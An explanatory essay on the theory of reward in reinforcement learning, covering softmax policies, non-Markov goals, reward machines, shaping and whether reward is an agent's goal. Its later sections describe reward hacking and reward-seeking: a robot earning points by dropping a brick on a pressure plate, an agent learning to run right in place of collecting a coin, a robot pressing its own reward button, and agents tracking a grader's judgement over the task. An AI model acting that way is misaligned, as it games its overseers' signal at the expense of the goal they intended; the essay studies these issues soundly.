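### How the proof works

The proof has three main steps:

1. By policy IIA, the ratio π(a)/π(b) is some function ψ of Q(a) − Q(b). With three actions, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c is the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which gives the softmax policy.
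2. Let f(p) be the value lost by removing an action of probability p. A menu must have the same value whichever order we add its actions in. For two actions, this means that Q(a) + f(π(b)) = Q(b) + f(π(a)), and three actions give a second equation. The function f(p) = −(1/β) ln(1 − p) solves both.
3. Adding up these contributions gives the formula for V(s), which equals the expected value of the chosen action plus H(π)/β. Substituting V into the recursive formula gives the soft Bellman equation.

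In the example, removing the action worth 9 loses −ln(1 − 0.269) = 0.31, which brings the menu back to 10.

Step 2 also has to exclude every other f. Pitis shows that the difference between a possible alternative and the logarithmic solution is continuous and is 0 at p = 0. If the difference has a maximum M at some p, the three-action equation implies that it also equals M at p(1 − p). Repeating this step gives probabilities that approach 0 where the difference is still M, so by continuity M must be 0. The same argument shows that the minimum is 0, so the alternative must equal the logarithmic solution.

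Both steps need three actions. People who train language models from human feedback often ask for comparisons between two responses, and with only two options the axioms allow choice rules other than softmax.

### Where the axioms fail

Pitis acknowledges that the theory relies heavily on value IIA, which is a strong assumption, and that it also assumes that having a choice is valuable. An owner who cares only about outcomes has little reason to accept the second assumption, because an agent that picks by softmax and never adapts produces the same lottery that chance could have imposed. The randomness can also reduce ordinary reward, since Pitis proves that when discounts are below 1, the actual expected return never falls as β rises and the policy becomes less random.

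The axioms don't determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. A value of β is therefore meaningful only for a given scale of rewards.

Discounts above 1 cause another difficulty. In one of Pitis's examples, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, while a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. Always taking the safe action is best, with a value of 20. But softmax also gives the risky action some probability, and if β is below about 0.38, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this case, because the distant future doesn't become negligible under a policy that always takes the risky action.

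Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is least plausible when some actions are near-duplicates. Pitis describes a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the remaining response 9%. With β = 1, increasing the number of responses from two distinct ones to all eleven also raises the entropy bonus from 0.69 to 2.40, even though the nine extra paraphrases add no new content.

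The nested logit model is a possible remedy. In this model, the agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within the group. If the choice between groups is a tenth as sensitive to value as the choice within them, the paraphrases' combined probability falls to 56%. IIA then holds within each group but not across the whole menu, and the designer has to decide which actions count as similar.

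## Adding memory or changing the form of the objective

If a goal has no Markov reward, its owner can let the state record more of the past, or have the agent maximise something other than expected return. Which option helps depends on which axiom the goal violates. Extra memory can make a Markov reward possible when the goal satisfies the vNM axioms and violates only temporal γ-indifference, but not when the goal violates independence or continuity, as a limit on average emissions does.

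### A counter for the one-parcel goal

The owner who wants exactly one delivery needs a counter with three values: none, one and more. Researchers call the original state together with a record of this kind an augmented state. The reward can now depend on the counter:

| Counter before | Action | Reward | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deliver | +1 | One |
| One | Deliver | −1 | More |
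| More | Deliver | 0 | More |
| Any value | Wait | 0 | Unchanged |

Without discounting, the return is 1 for a history with exactly one delivery and 0 for every other history, which matches the owner's utilities. With a constant discount of 0.9, delivering on both of the first two steps would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, more than the 0 for never delivering, although the owner considers both complete failures.

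The counter works because delivering the first parcel and delivering the second are now different transitions, which can have different rewards. The Markov Reward Theorem also requires the owner to rank impossible sequences, such as delivering the first parcel twice. Adding up the rewards ranks these sequences, and the ranking doesn't affect any policy because the sequences never occur.

The robot has to see the counter too. Abel and colleagues raise this point when they ask whether a reward that depends on history also requires a larger state space. Suppose the task is to make exactly one delivery in two steps, and the robot can neither see the counter nor remember what it did. It must deliver with the same probability p on both steps, so it succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. A robot that sees the counter can succeed every time.

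*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a problem in an earlier system, RMLGym, which computed rewards from a record that the agent couldn't see. The same action in what looked to the agent like the same state could therefore earn different rewards. In the paper's experiments, agents that could see the record learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

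### Reward machines and reward bundles

The table above describes a reward machine, which has a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state. After each transition in the environment, one rule determines the machine's next internal state and another determines the reward. The agent's augmented state is the pair of environment state and machine state, so ten environment states and a three-state machine give at most 30 pairs.

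*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) presents another finite construction, called reward bundles. According to Bowling and colleagues, the paper's simple way of constructing states resolves the counterexample in which Alice wants different buttons pressed in two rooms. One solution is to record which button was pressed first and give a reward of 1 for pressing the other one in the second room. Both acceptable policies then have a return of γ, and both unacceptable ones a return of 0.

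Designers can generate these machines automatically from a goal stated in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Camacho, Chen and colleagues give the example of an assistive robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes medication once a day, soon after eating. Their method turns a formula for such a goal into an automaton that tracks how much of the goal the agent has fulfilled.

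*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) shows how to construct the smallest equivalent Markov decision process from formulas in a related logic, using the starting state to leave out combinations that can't occur. It also notes that if the reward arrives only when the whole sequence satisfies the formula, the agent gets no guidance along the way, so rewarding partial progress may help.

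Sometimes nobody knows in advance what the record should contain. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) shows how to learn this from people's ratings of whole trajectories. The reward model has a hidden state that carries information from one step to the next, so there is no need to assume that the rater judged each step separately.

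A finite machine can't count without limit. Suppose the robot must collect one empty box for every parcel it has delivered. A machine with k states must be in the same state after two different numbers of deliveries between 0 and k, and from then on it can't distinguish the two cases. Donnelly and colleagues remove this limit by letting the machine store variables, so it may have infinitely many states. In one of their examples, an agent that moves north by some distance must next move south by the same distance. If the number of parcels is bounded, for example because the van holds only 50, an ordinary reward machine is enough.

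### The smallest sufficient record

Haskell derives the record from the preference itself. The setting is a decision maker who consumes some amount in each of a finite number of periods, and who can compare whole lives, each made up of a history and a plan for what follows. The construction merges two histories of the same length if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same physical state.
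2. Whatever plan follows, the two resulting lives are equally good.
3. If the same consumption and the same next state follow both histories, the extended histories also meet these conditions.

It works backwards from complete histories, merging those with the same utility. The third condition is necessary because differences can cancel out. For example, two histories might be equally good on average under every plan, even though one is better than the other if it rains tomorrow and worse if it doesn't.

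For the one-parcel goal, these conditions produce the counter. Before the last step, histories fall into three groups: those with no delivery, those with one, and those with more than one. After the last step, the first and third groups merge because both are failures.

Haskell's construction merges at least as many histories as any other record that includes the physical state, reproduces the same utilities, and can be updated from its own value and the latest step. Suppose such a record has the same value after two histories. Both must end in the same physical state, and every plan must be equally good after both, because the record determines the utilities. If the same step is added to both histories, the record again has the same value for both. The two histories therefore meet all three conditions, so Haskell's construction merges them too.

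Two histories can fail the second condition even if the decision maker ranks all plans the same way after both. If the decision maker considers life better overall after one than after the other, the construction keeps the histories separate. The record is therefore the smallest that reproduces the utilities, but an agent that only has to choose well may need a smaller one.

Haskell also proves that the decision maker can evaluate plans recursively using this record. The proof assumes finitely many physical states and preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent, and that agree with given utilities for complete histories. The decision maker must prefer more consumption now if what follows is equally good, and present consumption must not affect how they rank risky futures with given utilities. For every risky future, some available plan must also give the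 same utility with certainty.

The one-parcel goal falls outside this theorem if deliveries count as consumption, because delivering is no better than waiting when both leave the same chance of success. More importantly for someone looking for a reward, the recursive formula can combine the present and the future in any increasing way, not just by addition, so a small record doesn't guarantee that a reward exists. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the record is small. If the past also limits which actions are possible, the state has to include that information.

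### Rewards for each token of a text

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the whole text so far, it contains the history. Any score for complete answers can then be written as a sum of Markov rewards, one for each token.

To construct the split, give every unfinished text any value you like, set the value of the prompt to 0, and let the value of each complete answer be its score. The reward for a token is the change in value that it brings. Suppose an answer of three tokens has a score of 0.9:

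| | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values after each token: 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Values after each token: 0, 0, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

This is the utility-difference reward of Bowling and colleagues applied to text. Both splits rank all lotteries over complete answers the same way, so the score doesn't determine how much each token contributed. A designer can choose whichever split makes learning easier.

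The construction fails if the reward depends on a summary that omits something relevant. Suppose a good answer contains exactly one recommendation, but the summary covers only the latest sentence. The reward then can't depend on whether an earlier sentence already made a recommendation, which is the same problem as with the robot that has no counter.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure what a summary loses when a reward model scores whole answers. The model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list. The researchers compare the model's prediction error with the lowest error possible for anyone who knew exactly how often people prefer each answer to each other one. They prove that the excess is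 the sum of two parts:

- The embedding loss comes from giving the same embedding to answers that people treat differently.
- The agreement cost comes from preferences between embeddings that no single score can reproduce.

In one example, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. An embedding that merges answers 1 and 3 must give them equal scores, so it predicts an even split between them. An embedding that separates all three allows different scores, but the differences between scores must add up to zero around the cycle. To match the preferences, each difference would have to be ln 2, and the three would add up to about 2.08, not zero.

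If the pairs are drawn at random from the three answers, the lowest possible excess error is about 0.038 with either embedding. All of this error is embedding loss if the embedding merges answers 1 and 3, and agreement cost if it keeps all three separate.

Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic data and three real sets of preferences. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A scoring function that is able to ignore the added detail can always do at least as well as before, so the intermediate optimum must come from limits on the scoring function, the data or the training, not from the extra information itself.

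More memory doesn't help in the example, because the pooled preferences form a cycle and so violate transitivity. No reward can fit them all, even one computed from the full text.

### Changing what the agent maximises

Goals that violate the vNM axioms need a different objective. Average reward and lexicographic rewards, discussed earlier, are two options. Another is to maximise the probability that a temporal logic formula is true, without translating the formula into rewards. A fourth is to score the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean.

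Ávila Pires and colleagues develop a general method for objectives of this last kind in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They add to the state a number called the stock. The designer chooses its starting value, and after each reward r it changes according to the rule

new stock = (old stock + r)/γ

Suppose an owner wants a return as close as possible to 10, with a discount of 0.9. The stock starts at −10. If the first reward is 4, the stock becomes (−10 + 4)/0.9 ≈ −6.67. The agent then needs a return of 6.67 from the next step onwards, since 4 + 0.9 × 6.67 ≈ 10, and it doesn't need to know how it earned the 4.

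For tasks of limited length, dynamic programming with the stock works if the objective meets two conditions. The first, indifference to mixtures, requires that if one policy does at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does at least as well when the starting point is random. The second, indifference to γ, requires that if one distribution is at least as good as another, it remains so after every outcome in both is multiplied by γ. The paper proves that the method can fail if either condition is not met.

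An owner who wants the highest chance of exceeding a target by more than 1 violates the second condition. This owner prefers a certain excess of 1.05 to an even chance of an excess of 5. Multiplying both excesses by 0.9 reverses the preference, because the certain excess falls to 0.945, which is below 1, while the other falls only to 4.5. The owner can solve the problem by raising the target by 1 and maximizing the chance of exceeding it, because multiplying by γ never changes whether a number is positive.

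The method can fail in endless discounted tasks. Suppose an agent can wait and receive 0, or stop and receive 1, and its owner wants the highest chance of a positive return. Waiting one more step never lowers that chance, because the agent can still stop later, but if it always waits, its return is 0. To exclude such cases, the paper assumes that a small change in the distribution of returns changes the score by at most a proportional amount. This assumption is enough for the method to work, but nobody knows whether it is necessary.

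Without discounting, the method can optimise any expected utility of the total reward in a task of limited length, not just the expected total and exponential utility. For the owner who values a total at its square root, the agent's new reward is the increase in the square root, so earning 11 is worth 3.32 if it has earned nothing so far and 0.54 if it has already earned 100. The changed objective becomes an ordinary reward once the stock is added to the state.

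The stock can also help with some goals that violate independence. One is to maximise the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 20%, which is known as conditional value-at-risk. If G is the return, this average equals the highest value, over all numbers b, of

b + E[min(G − b, 0)]/0.2

For a plan that yields 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, the best choice is b = 10, and the result is 10 − 1/0.2 = 5. For a fixed b, the formula is an expected utility, which the agent can maximise using the stock. The designer searches for the best b. But an agent that repeated this search halfway through the task might choose a different b and abandon its plan, so the original goal can still violate sequential consistency.

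The researchers tested the approach by training an agent on the video game Pong. They could direct the same trained agent towards various final scores by changing only the starting stock.

### Comparing seventeen kinds of objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, which they call formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can produce. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, including randomised ones, and assume that any discount is constant. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, they determine whether the first can express the second.

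Several of the differences are easy to see in simple cases:

- **Continuity.** Suppose an agent leaves the depot with probability p at each step. A formula that says "eventually leave" is true with probability 1 for every positive p, and with probability 0 if p is 0. The expected return from a Markov reward or a reward machine can't jump like this, because a tiny change in the policy changes it only slightly.
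- **Degrees of success.** A formula in temporal logic is either true or false of a trajectory. If nothing is random, it therefore can't rank three policies as good, better and best, but Markov rewards can.
- **Early events.** Average reward can't distinguish between policies that differ only at the beginning.

A reward evaluated by its expected value can't express a threshold on probability, however much memory it has. Suppose the owner wants a delivery probability of at least 0.5 and is indifferent between probabilities above that. Suppose also that there are only two possible trajectories, worth x if the parcel arrives and y if it doesn't. A policy that delivers with probability p is then worth px + (1 − p)y. Since the owner is indifferent between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, x must equal y. But then p = 0.1 would be just as good, which contradicts the owner's preference. Applying a function to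 the expected return solves the problem. If x = 1 and y = 0, the expected return is p, and the function can map values of 0.5 or more to 1 and lower values to 0.

Applying an arbitrary function to the return of each trajectory, and then averaging, is as expressive as assigning an arbitrary number to every trajectory, because a single return can encode the whole history. For example, suppose eight transitions have rewards 1 to 8 and the discount is 0.1. A trajectory that begins with transitions 3, 1 and 4 then has a return that begins 3.14, and the function can recover the history from the digits. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that results like this depend on allowing functions that may be of little practical use. Similarly, their most expressive formalisms with several rewards may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 300 rewards for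 ten states and three actions.

The researchers conclude that no formalism is both dominant in expressive power and easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressive power but don't assess how hard each formalism is to optimise. They say only that they suspect the most expressive ones are intractable in general. The comparison also leaves out the main practical advantage of reward machines, because it doesn't let policies depend on the machine's state. The researchers advise practitioners to choose a formalism to suit the task, since reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can each express some ranking that the other two can't.

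### Does unlimited memory make the hypothesis empty?

Bowling and colleagues note that if the reward may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis holds "trivially" for every preference that satisfies the vNM axioms. Someone might object that the hypothesis is then uninformative, because the designer needs to know the utility of every history before writing the reward.

The objection is too strong, because the hypothesis still excludes some goals even with unlimited memory, as the threshold on probability shows. But for anyone who accepts the vNM axioms, a history-based reward does add nothing beyond their utility function. How much memory a goal needs is still informative. In a task of 20 steps with two actions, a reward for every possible history requires a table of about two million entries. The one-parcel goal needs only six, one for each combination of counter value and action. The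 designer can write those six entries without knowing the best route or even where the customer lives, so the robot still has something to learn.

Memory also affects how fast an agent can learn. Abel and colleagues doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning in general, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. After a thousand attempts at the 20-step task, an agent that treats every history as a separate case has seen less than 0.1% of the complete histories. Abel and Ho observe that much of the interest in reward has had little to do with what it can express. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, so they fit many existing planning and learning methods.

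The difficulty of adding memory depends on how many histories the agent must tell apart and how hard it is to compute the reward from the record. Counting stored numbers doesn't measure this, since the return of 3.14… encodes an entire history in one number. With language models, storing the history is easy because the text is already there. The hard part is scoring texts that nobody has rated, so the reward model has to generalise from rated ones, and its designer has to decide which differences between texts need not affect the score.

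## Whether the reward signal is the agent's utility

In the Markov Reward Theorem, utility belongs to whole histories, and the utility of a history is its return. A single reward r(t) is the utility of a history in which only t happens. If a reward that expresses an owner's goal gives a robot 10 for handing over a parcel, then 10 is the utility of a history containing only the handover, and it need not measure how strongly the robot desires the handover.

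We can't use that number to compare longer sequences without also knowing the discount. Suppose the parcel robot keeps its rewards of −1 for each stretch of driving, 10 for the handover and 0 for waiting in the ditch, but its discount falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The returns of Fast, Slow and Lost become 4, 1 and −1. The shortcut now has an expected return of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1) = 2.5, against 1 for the road, so the robot's preference reverses and it crosses the field.

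### How much of the reward a preference determines

Someone who knows the owner's whole preference relation can recover the reward up to a positive scale factor, because the relation covers histories of every length, including unfinished ones. Usually we know only part of it, such as how the owner ranks policies from a given starting state or what the best policy does, and many different rewards fit that information.

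Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a large family of such rewards while studying shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards for progress. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The optimal policies stay the same whatever Φ is.

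To prove this, we add up the discounted extra rewards along a trajectory that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃:

- First step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms in the middle cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), or γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. In an endless task with finitely many states and a discount below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. In a task that ends, it is zero at the end because the designer sets Φ to zero in the final states. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. The same argument works from any other state, so the best actions don't change in any state.

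Take a heating controller for a building that is either cold or warm. At each step the controller can leave the building as it is or change it, and the discount is 0.9. Here are two rewards for it:

| Transition | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay cold | 0 | 0 |
| Warm up | 0 | 9 |
| Keep warm | 1 | 0 |
| Let cool | 0 | −10 |

Reward B is reward A plus shaping, with Φ = 0 for cold and Φ = 10 for warm. For instance, keeping the building warm earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 under reward B.

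From a cold start, a controller that warms the building and keeps it warm gets a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under reward A. Under reward B it gets 9 immediately and nothing afterwards. A controller that leaves the building cold gets 0 under both rewards. One that keeps switching between cold and warm also gets 0 under both, because under reward B the discounted penalty of 0.9 × 10 for each cooling cancels the 9 for the warming before it. From a warm start, every policy's return is 10 lower under reward B. Yet someone who saw only reward B might conclude that the owner likes heating buildings up and doesn't care whether they stay warm.

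The two rewards differ on unfinished histories. A history that consists only of warming up has a utility of 0 under reward A, the same as doing nothing, and 9 under reward B. An owner can therefore rule out at least one of the rewards by comparing that history with the empty one, but not by ranking only endless policies.

Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task is also a form of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it does not change which policies are best. It can change them in a task that ends, because Φ must then be zero in the final states. This is why adding 1 to all of the parcel robot's rewards changed the owner's break-even chance.

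Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other transformation except rescaling can make an optimal policy suboptimal unless we assume more about the environment. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a marathon runner who rewards herself for each day on which she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for slowing down, her best plan is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up. The heating controller has the same problem if we add to reward A the bonus of 9 for warming up but not the penalty for cooling. Switching back and forth then has a return of about 47, compared with 18 for keeping the building warm.

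If the reward can depend on which state an action leads to, there is another way for different rewards to give the same ranking of policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes changes that redistribute an action's reward among the possible next states while keeping its average the same. The parcel robot earns −1 for taking the shortcut. It could instead earn 2 when the shortcut leads to the door and −8 when it leads to the ditch, and the average would still be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−8) = −1. The road would still score 6.2 and the shortcut 5.3.

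But this change is safe only if the shortcut works 70% of the time. In a town where it works 77% of the time, the original reward gives the shortcut 5.93 and the altered one gives it 6.63, so one robot takes the road and the other crosses the field. Shaping avoids this risk because it preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Skalse and colleagues also describe every reward that has the same optimal policies as a given one in a given environment. To construct such a reward, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state. Give each optimal action a reward that makes

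reward + γ × (average of Ψ over the next states)

exactly equal to Ψ(s), and give every other action a reward that makes this sum smaller. Ψ(s) is then the value of acting optimally from s, and no other action can do better.

With Ψ = 0 everywhere, the heating controller gets a reward of 0 for warming the building up and for keeping it warm, and the rewards for leaving it cold and for letting it cool can be any negative numbers. If both are −1, staying cold forever has a return of −10, and switching back and forth from a cold start has a return of about −4.7. If we change the reward for letting the building cool to −5, the return from switching falls to about −23.7, which is worse than staying cold. Someone who watched only a perfect controller could not tell which reward it had, because it would never leave the building cold or let it cool.

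Skalse and colleagues treat this ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the right answer for the observer's intended use. An observer who wants to copy the controller in an identical building can use any of these rewards. But to learn which mistakes the owner minds most, the observer needs other evidence, such as comparisons between bad policies.

### Three separate claims

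People who disagree about whether an agent's reward is its goal may be disagreeing about any of these claims:

- Some reward expresses the owner's preference.
- The signal that trains the agent expresses the owner's preference.
- The trained agent represents that signal or pursues it.

The representation theorems show only that a suitable reward exists for preferences that satisfy their axioms. Suppose the parcel owner's goal satisfies all five axioms, and the owner puts a pressure plate on the customer's doorstep that sends the robot 10 points when something heavy lands on it. The robot gets the same 10 points for dropping a brick there as for delivering a parcel, so the training signal doesn't express the owner's goal, although another reward would have.

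An agent trained on a correct reward signal can still learn a different aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a well-known case in which an agent playing a video game earned reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

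An agent can also fail to act on a goal it has. Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in many experiments. They reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in its pursuit, so someone with a consistent goal may make inconsistent choices. The reply is reasonable, but if choices don't reveal the goal, something else has to determine what it is.

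A reading we can call constructivist treats utility as only a numerical summary of preferences, while the realist reading treats it as a quantity in the agent that explains its preferences. Reward can also be read either way, but the realist has a stronger case with reward than with utility.

### Reward as an encoding

The freedom to reshape rewards strongly supports the constructivist view. Perfect controllers with rewards A and B behave identically. If a reward were what a controller wanted, the first would want warm buildings and the second would want to heat up cold ones, but this difference would not explain any of their behavior.

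Abel and Ho develop this idea by comparing goals with language. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but mean the same thing. They treat rewards, and the values computed from them, as syntax, and preferences over policies as the meaning. On this view, shaping changes a goal's syntax but not its meaning. They add that a preference doesn't determine a reward until someone also decides how rewards combine, for example by a discounted sum or an average.

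The wording of a goal can still matter. In another of their examples, one person wants to eat out less and another wants to cook at home more. The goals are nearly the same, but the second is easier to plan for, because thinking of a dish is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

The analogy doesn't settle what a reward means. Rewards A and B are synonyms if a reward's meaning is the ranking it gives to policies that run forever, but not if it is the ranking of finite histories, as in the Markov Reward Theorem. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues describe preferences as "just another language for characterizing goals". If that is right, translating a reward into a preference gives another description of the goal, not the goal itself.

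A different argument for treating reward as a tool comes from experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, they scored simulated animals by a fitness function and searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness. One kind of animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step it wasn't hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat.

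The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The animals learned by Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps. This was the best reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal received 0.04 less reward when it was also thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because animals that found water too rewarding didn't eat often enough.

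In a second experiment, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward function gave a hungry animal more reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. Animals with this reward function spent the first 10,000 steps learning to open empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as the food arrived. Their behaviour looks like curiosity, and a designer who rewarded only eating would have given no reward for it.

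In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis propose that designers keep their own goal fixed and choose whichever reward leads the agent to serve it best. An agent that could work out the best policy for the designer's goal would do no better with any other reward, so a different reward helps only when the agent is limited in what it can learn or compute. All real agents have such limits, so the best reward for training an agent may well differ from the one that expresses the designer's goal.

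Some planning agents use no reward. The agents in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) maximise the chance of reaching a goal without violating constraints.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the realist reading based on how agents learn. The essay discusses policy-gradient methods, which run a policy and then adjust the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely. These methods use the reward to update the network, but the reward need not appear in anything the network computes.

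Turner claims that agents trained in this way won't primarily value their reward signal. Turner also claims that reward isn't a kind of utility, because its function is to strengthen some of the agent's ways of thinking, and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its associations with pleasure.

The main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, mostly recognising rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to seek the button. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot care about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

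Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward needn't produce agents that care about reward above all, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness and didn't produce people who care about fitness above all. Also, if the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, training selects just as strongly for binning rubbish as for getting reward. If all the bins were red, it would select equally for putting things into red containers.

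Theorems about learning don't establish that the reward signal is the agent's utility either. Some algorithms are guaranteed to reach a policy that maximises reward under certain conditions, but these include something like trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

The reply about selection works only when reward and task always go together, so that training favours neither aim. When a trainer's judgement is unreliable, an agent that tracks the judgement gets more reward than one that tracks the task. Højmark and colleagues add that working out what a grader wants is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, whereas skill at binning rubbish helps only with that task. Turner allowed in 2022 that a broad range of training tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking for this reason.

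The claim that reward isn't a kind of utility is also too strong if it applies to every reward. Reward A expresses an owner's ranking of heating policies and can also drive a learning algorithm. Turner is right that a reward that drives a learning algorithm doesn't necessarily express a preference. Whether it does depends on how the designer chose the numbers.

### Reward as something real

The best argument for the realist reading is that a reward signal, unlike a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, is something the agent receives. It arrives at a particular moment, a program can store it, and it changes what the agent does next. The utility of 0.8 for Slow summarises the owner's choices between gambles, and it needn't exist anywhere before someone calculates it.

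Rewards A and B rank all policies in the same way, but shaping makes agents learn differently from them. Suppose two Q-learning controllers start with all value estimates at zero and move an estimate halfway towards the latest evidence at each step. When the controller with reward A first warms the building, it receives 0 and its estimate for warming up stays at 0. The controller with reward B receives 9 and raises its estimate to 4.5, so it already prefers warming up to staying cold.

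The constructivist can answer with a result from Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ. If the controller with reward A starts with estimates of 10 for both actions in the warm state, then when it first warms the building, its estimate for that action rises by half of 0 + 0.9 × 10, which is again 4.5. The two controllers also behave identically if each chooses by comparing its estimates for the actions available in its present state. The reward and the starting estimates therefore cause the learning together, and a designer can move part of one into the other.

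The realist's case is stronger for agents that plan. Some of them learn a model that predicts reward, then search for the plan with the highest predicted total. The prediction is a quantity inside the agent, it explains each choice, and editing it would change the agent's plans without further training. According to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner concedes the point for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but doubts that real training leads to anything like it.

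Even in a planning agent, the predicted reward may not be a prediction of the signal. Suppose the parcel robot considers dropping a stone on the pressure plate. This plan gets a low score if the robot's model learned to recognise parcels on doorsteps, and a high score if it learned that weight on the plate brings points. Both models may fit all the training data equally well, but the robot pursues parcels on doorsteps with the first and the signal with the second.

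Abel and Ho give a further reason to think that agents represent goals. A rat might learn one route that collects a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the large piece and a small pink one. If it averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route. Experimenters can test for such representations by making something less rewarding, or moving it, and seeing whether the animal changes its behaviour at once or continues out of habit. But a rat that passes this test may represent cheese and not the signal that cheese produces in its brain.

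### The evolutionary argument

Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's own brain generates all of its rewards, for example through the dopamine system. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, doubt that a single number can serve as a living thing's reward signal. They cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different prediction errors, each tied to particular features of the situation. If so, a single reward for an animal would at best summarize several signals.

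They also argue that organisms violate the axioms. Evolution produces species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better, so completeness fails. Within one organism, temperature, acidity and similar quantities have lethal limits, so a drive to regulate them sets a minimum to meet rather than an amount to maximise. An organism that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a fixed limit therefore faces a constrained problem, and its preferences violate independence.

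Neither argument shows that an animal's preferences violate the axioms. A grasshopper never has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper, so it could rank all its own options even though nobody can rank the two species. Hamidi and Deacon deny that evolution has purposes, so on their view it has no preferences that could be incomplete. Lethal limits take effect within particular histories, so an animal can satisfy independence by giving a very low utility to histories in which it dies and maximising expected utility. Independence fails only if the animal holds its average risk below a threshold, and the existence of lethal limits doesn't show that it does.

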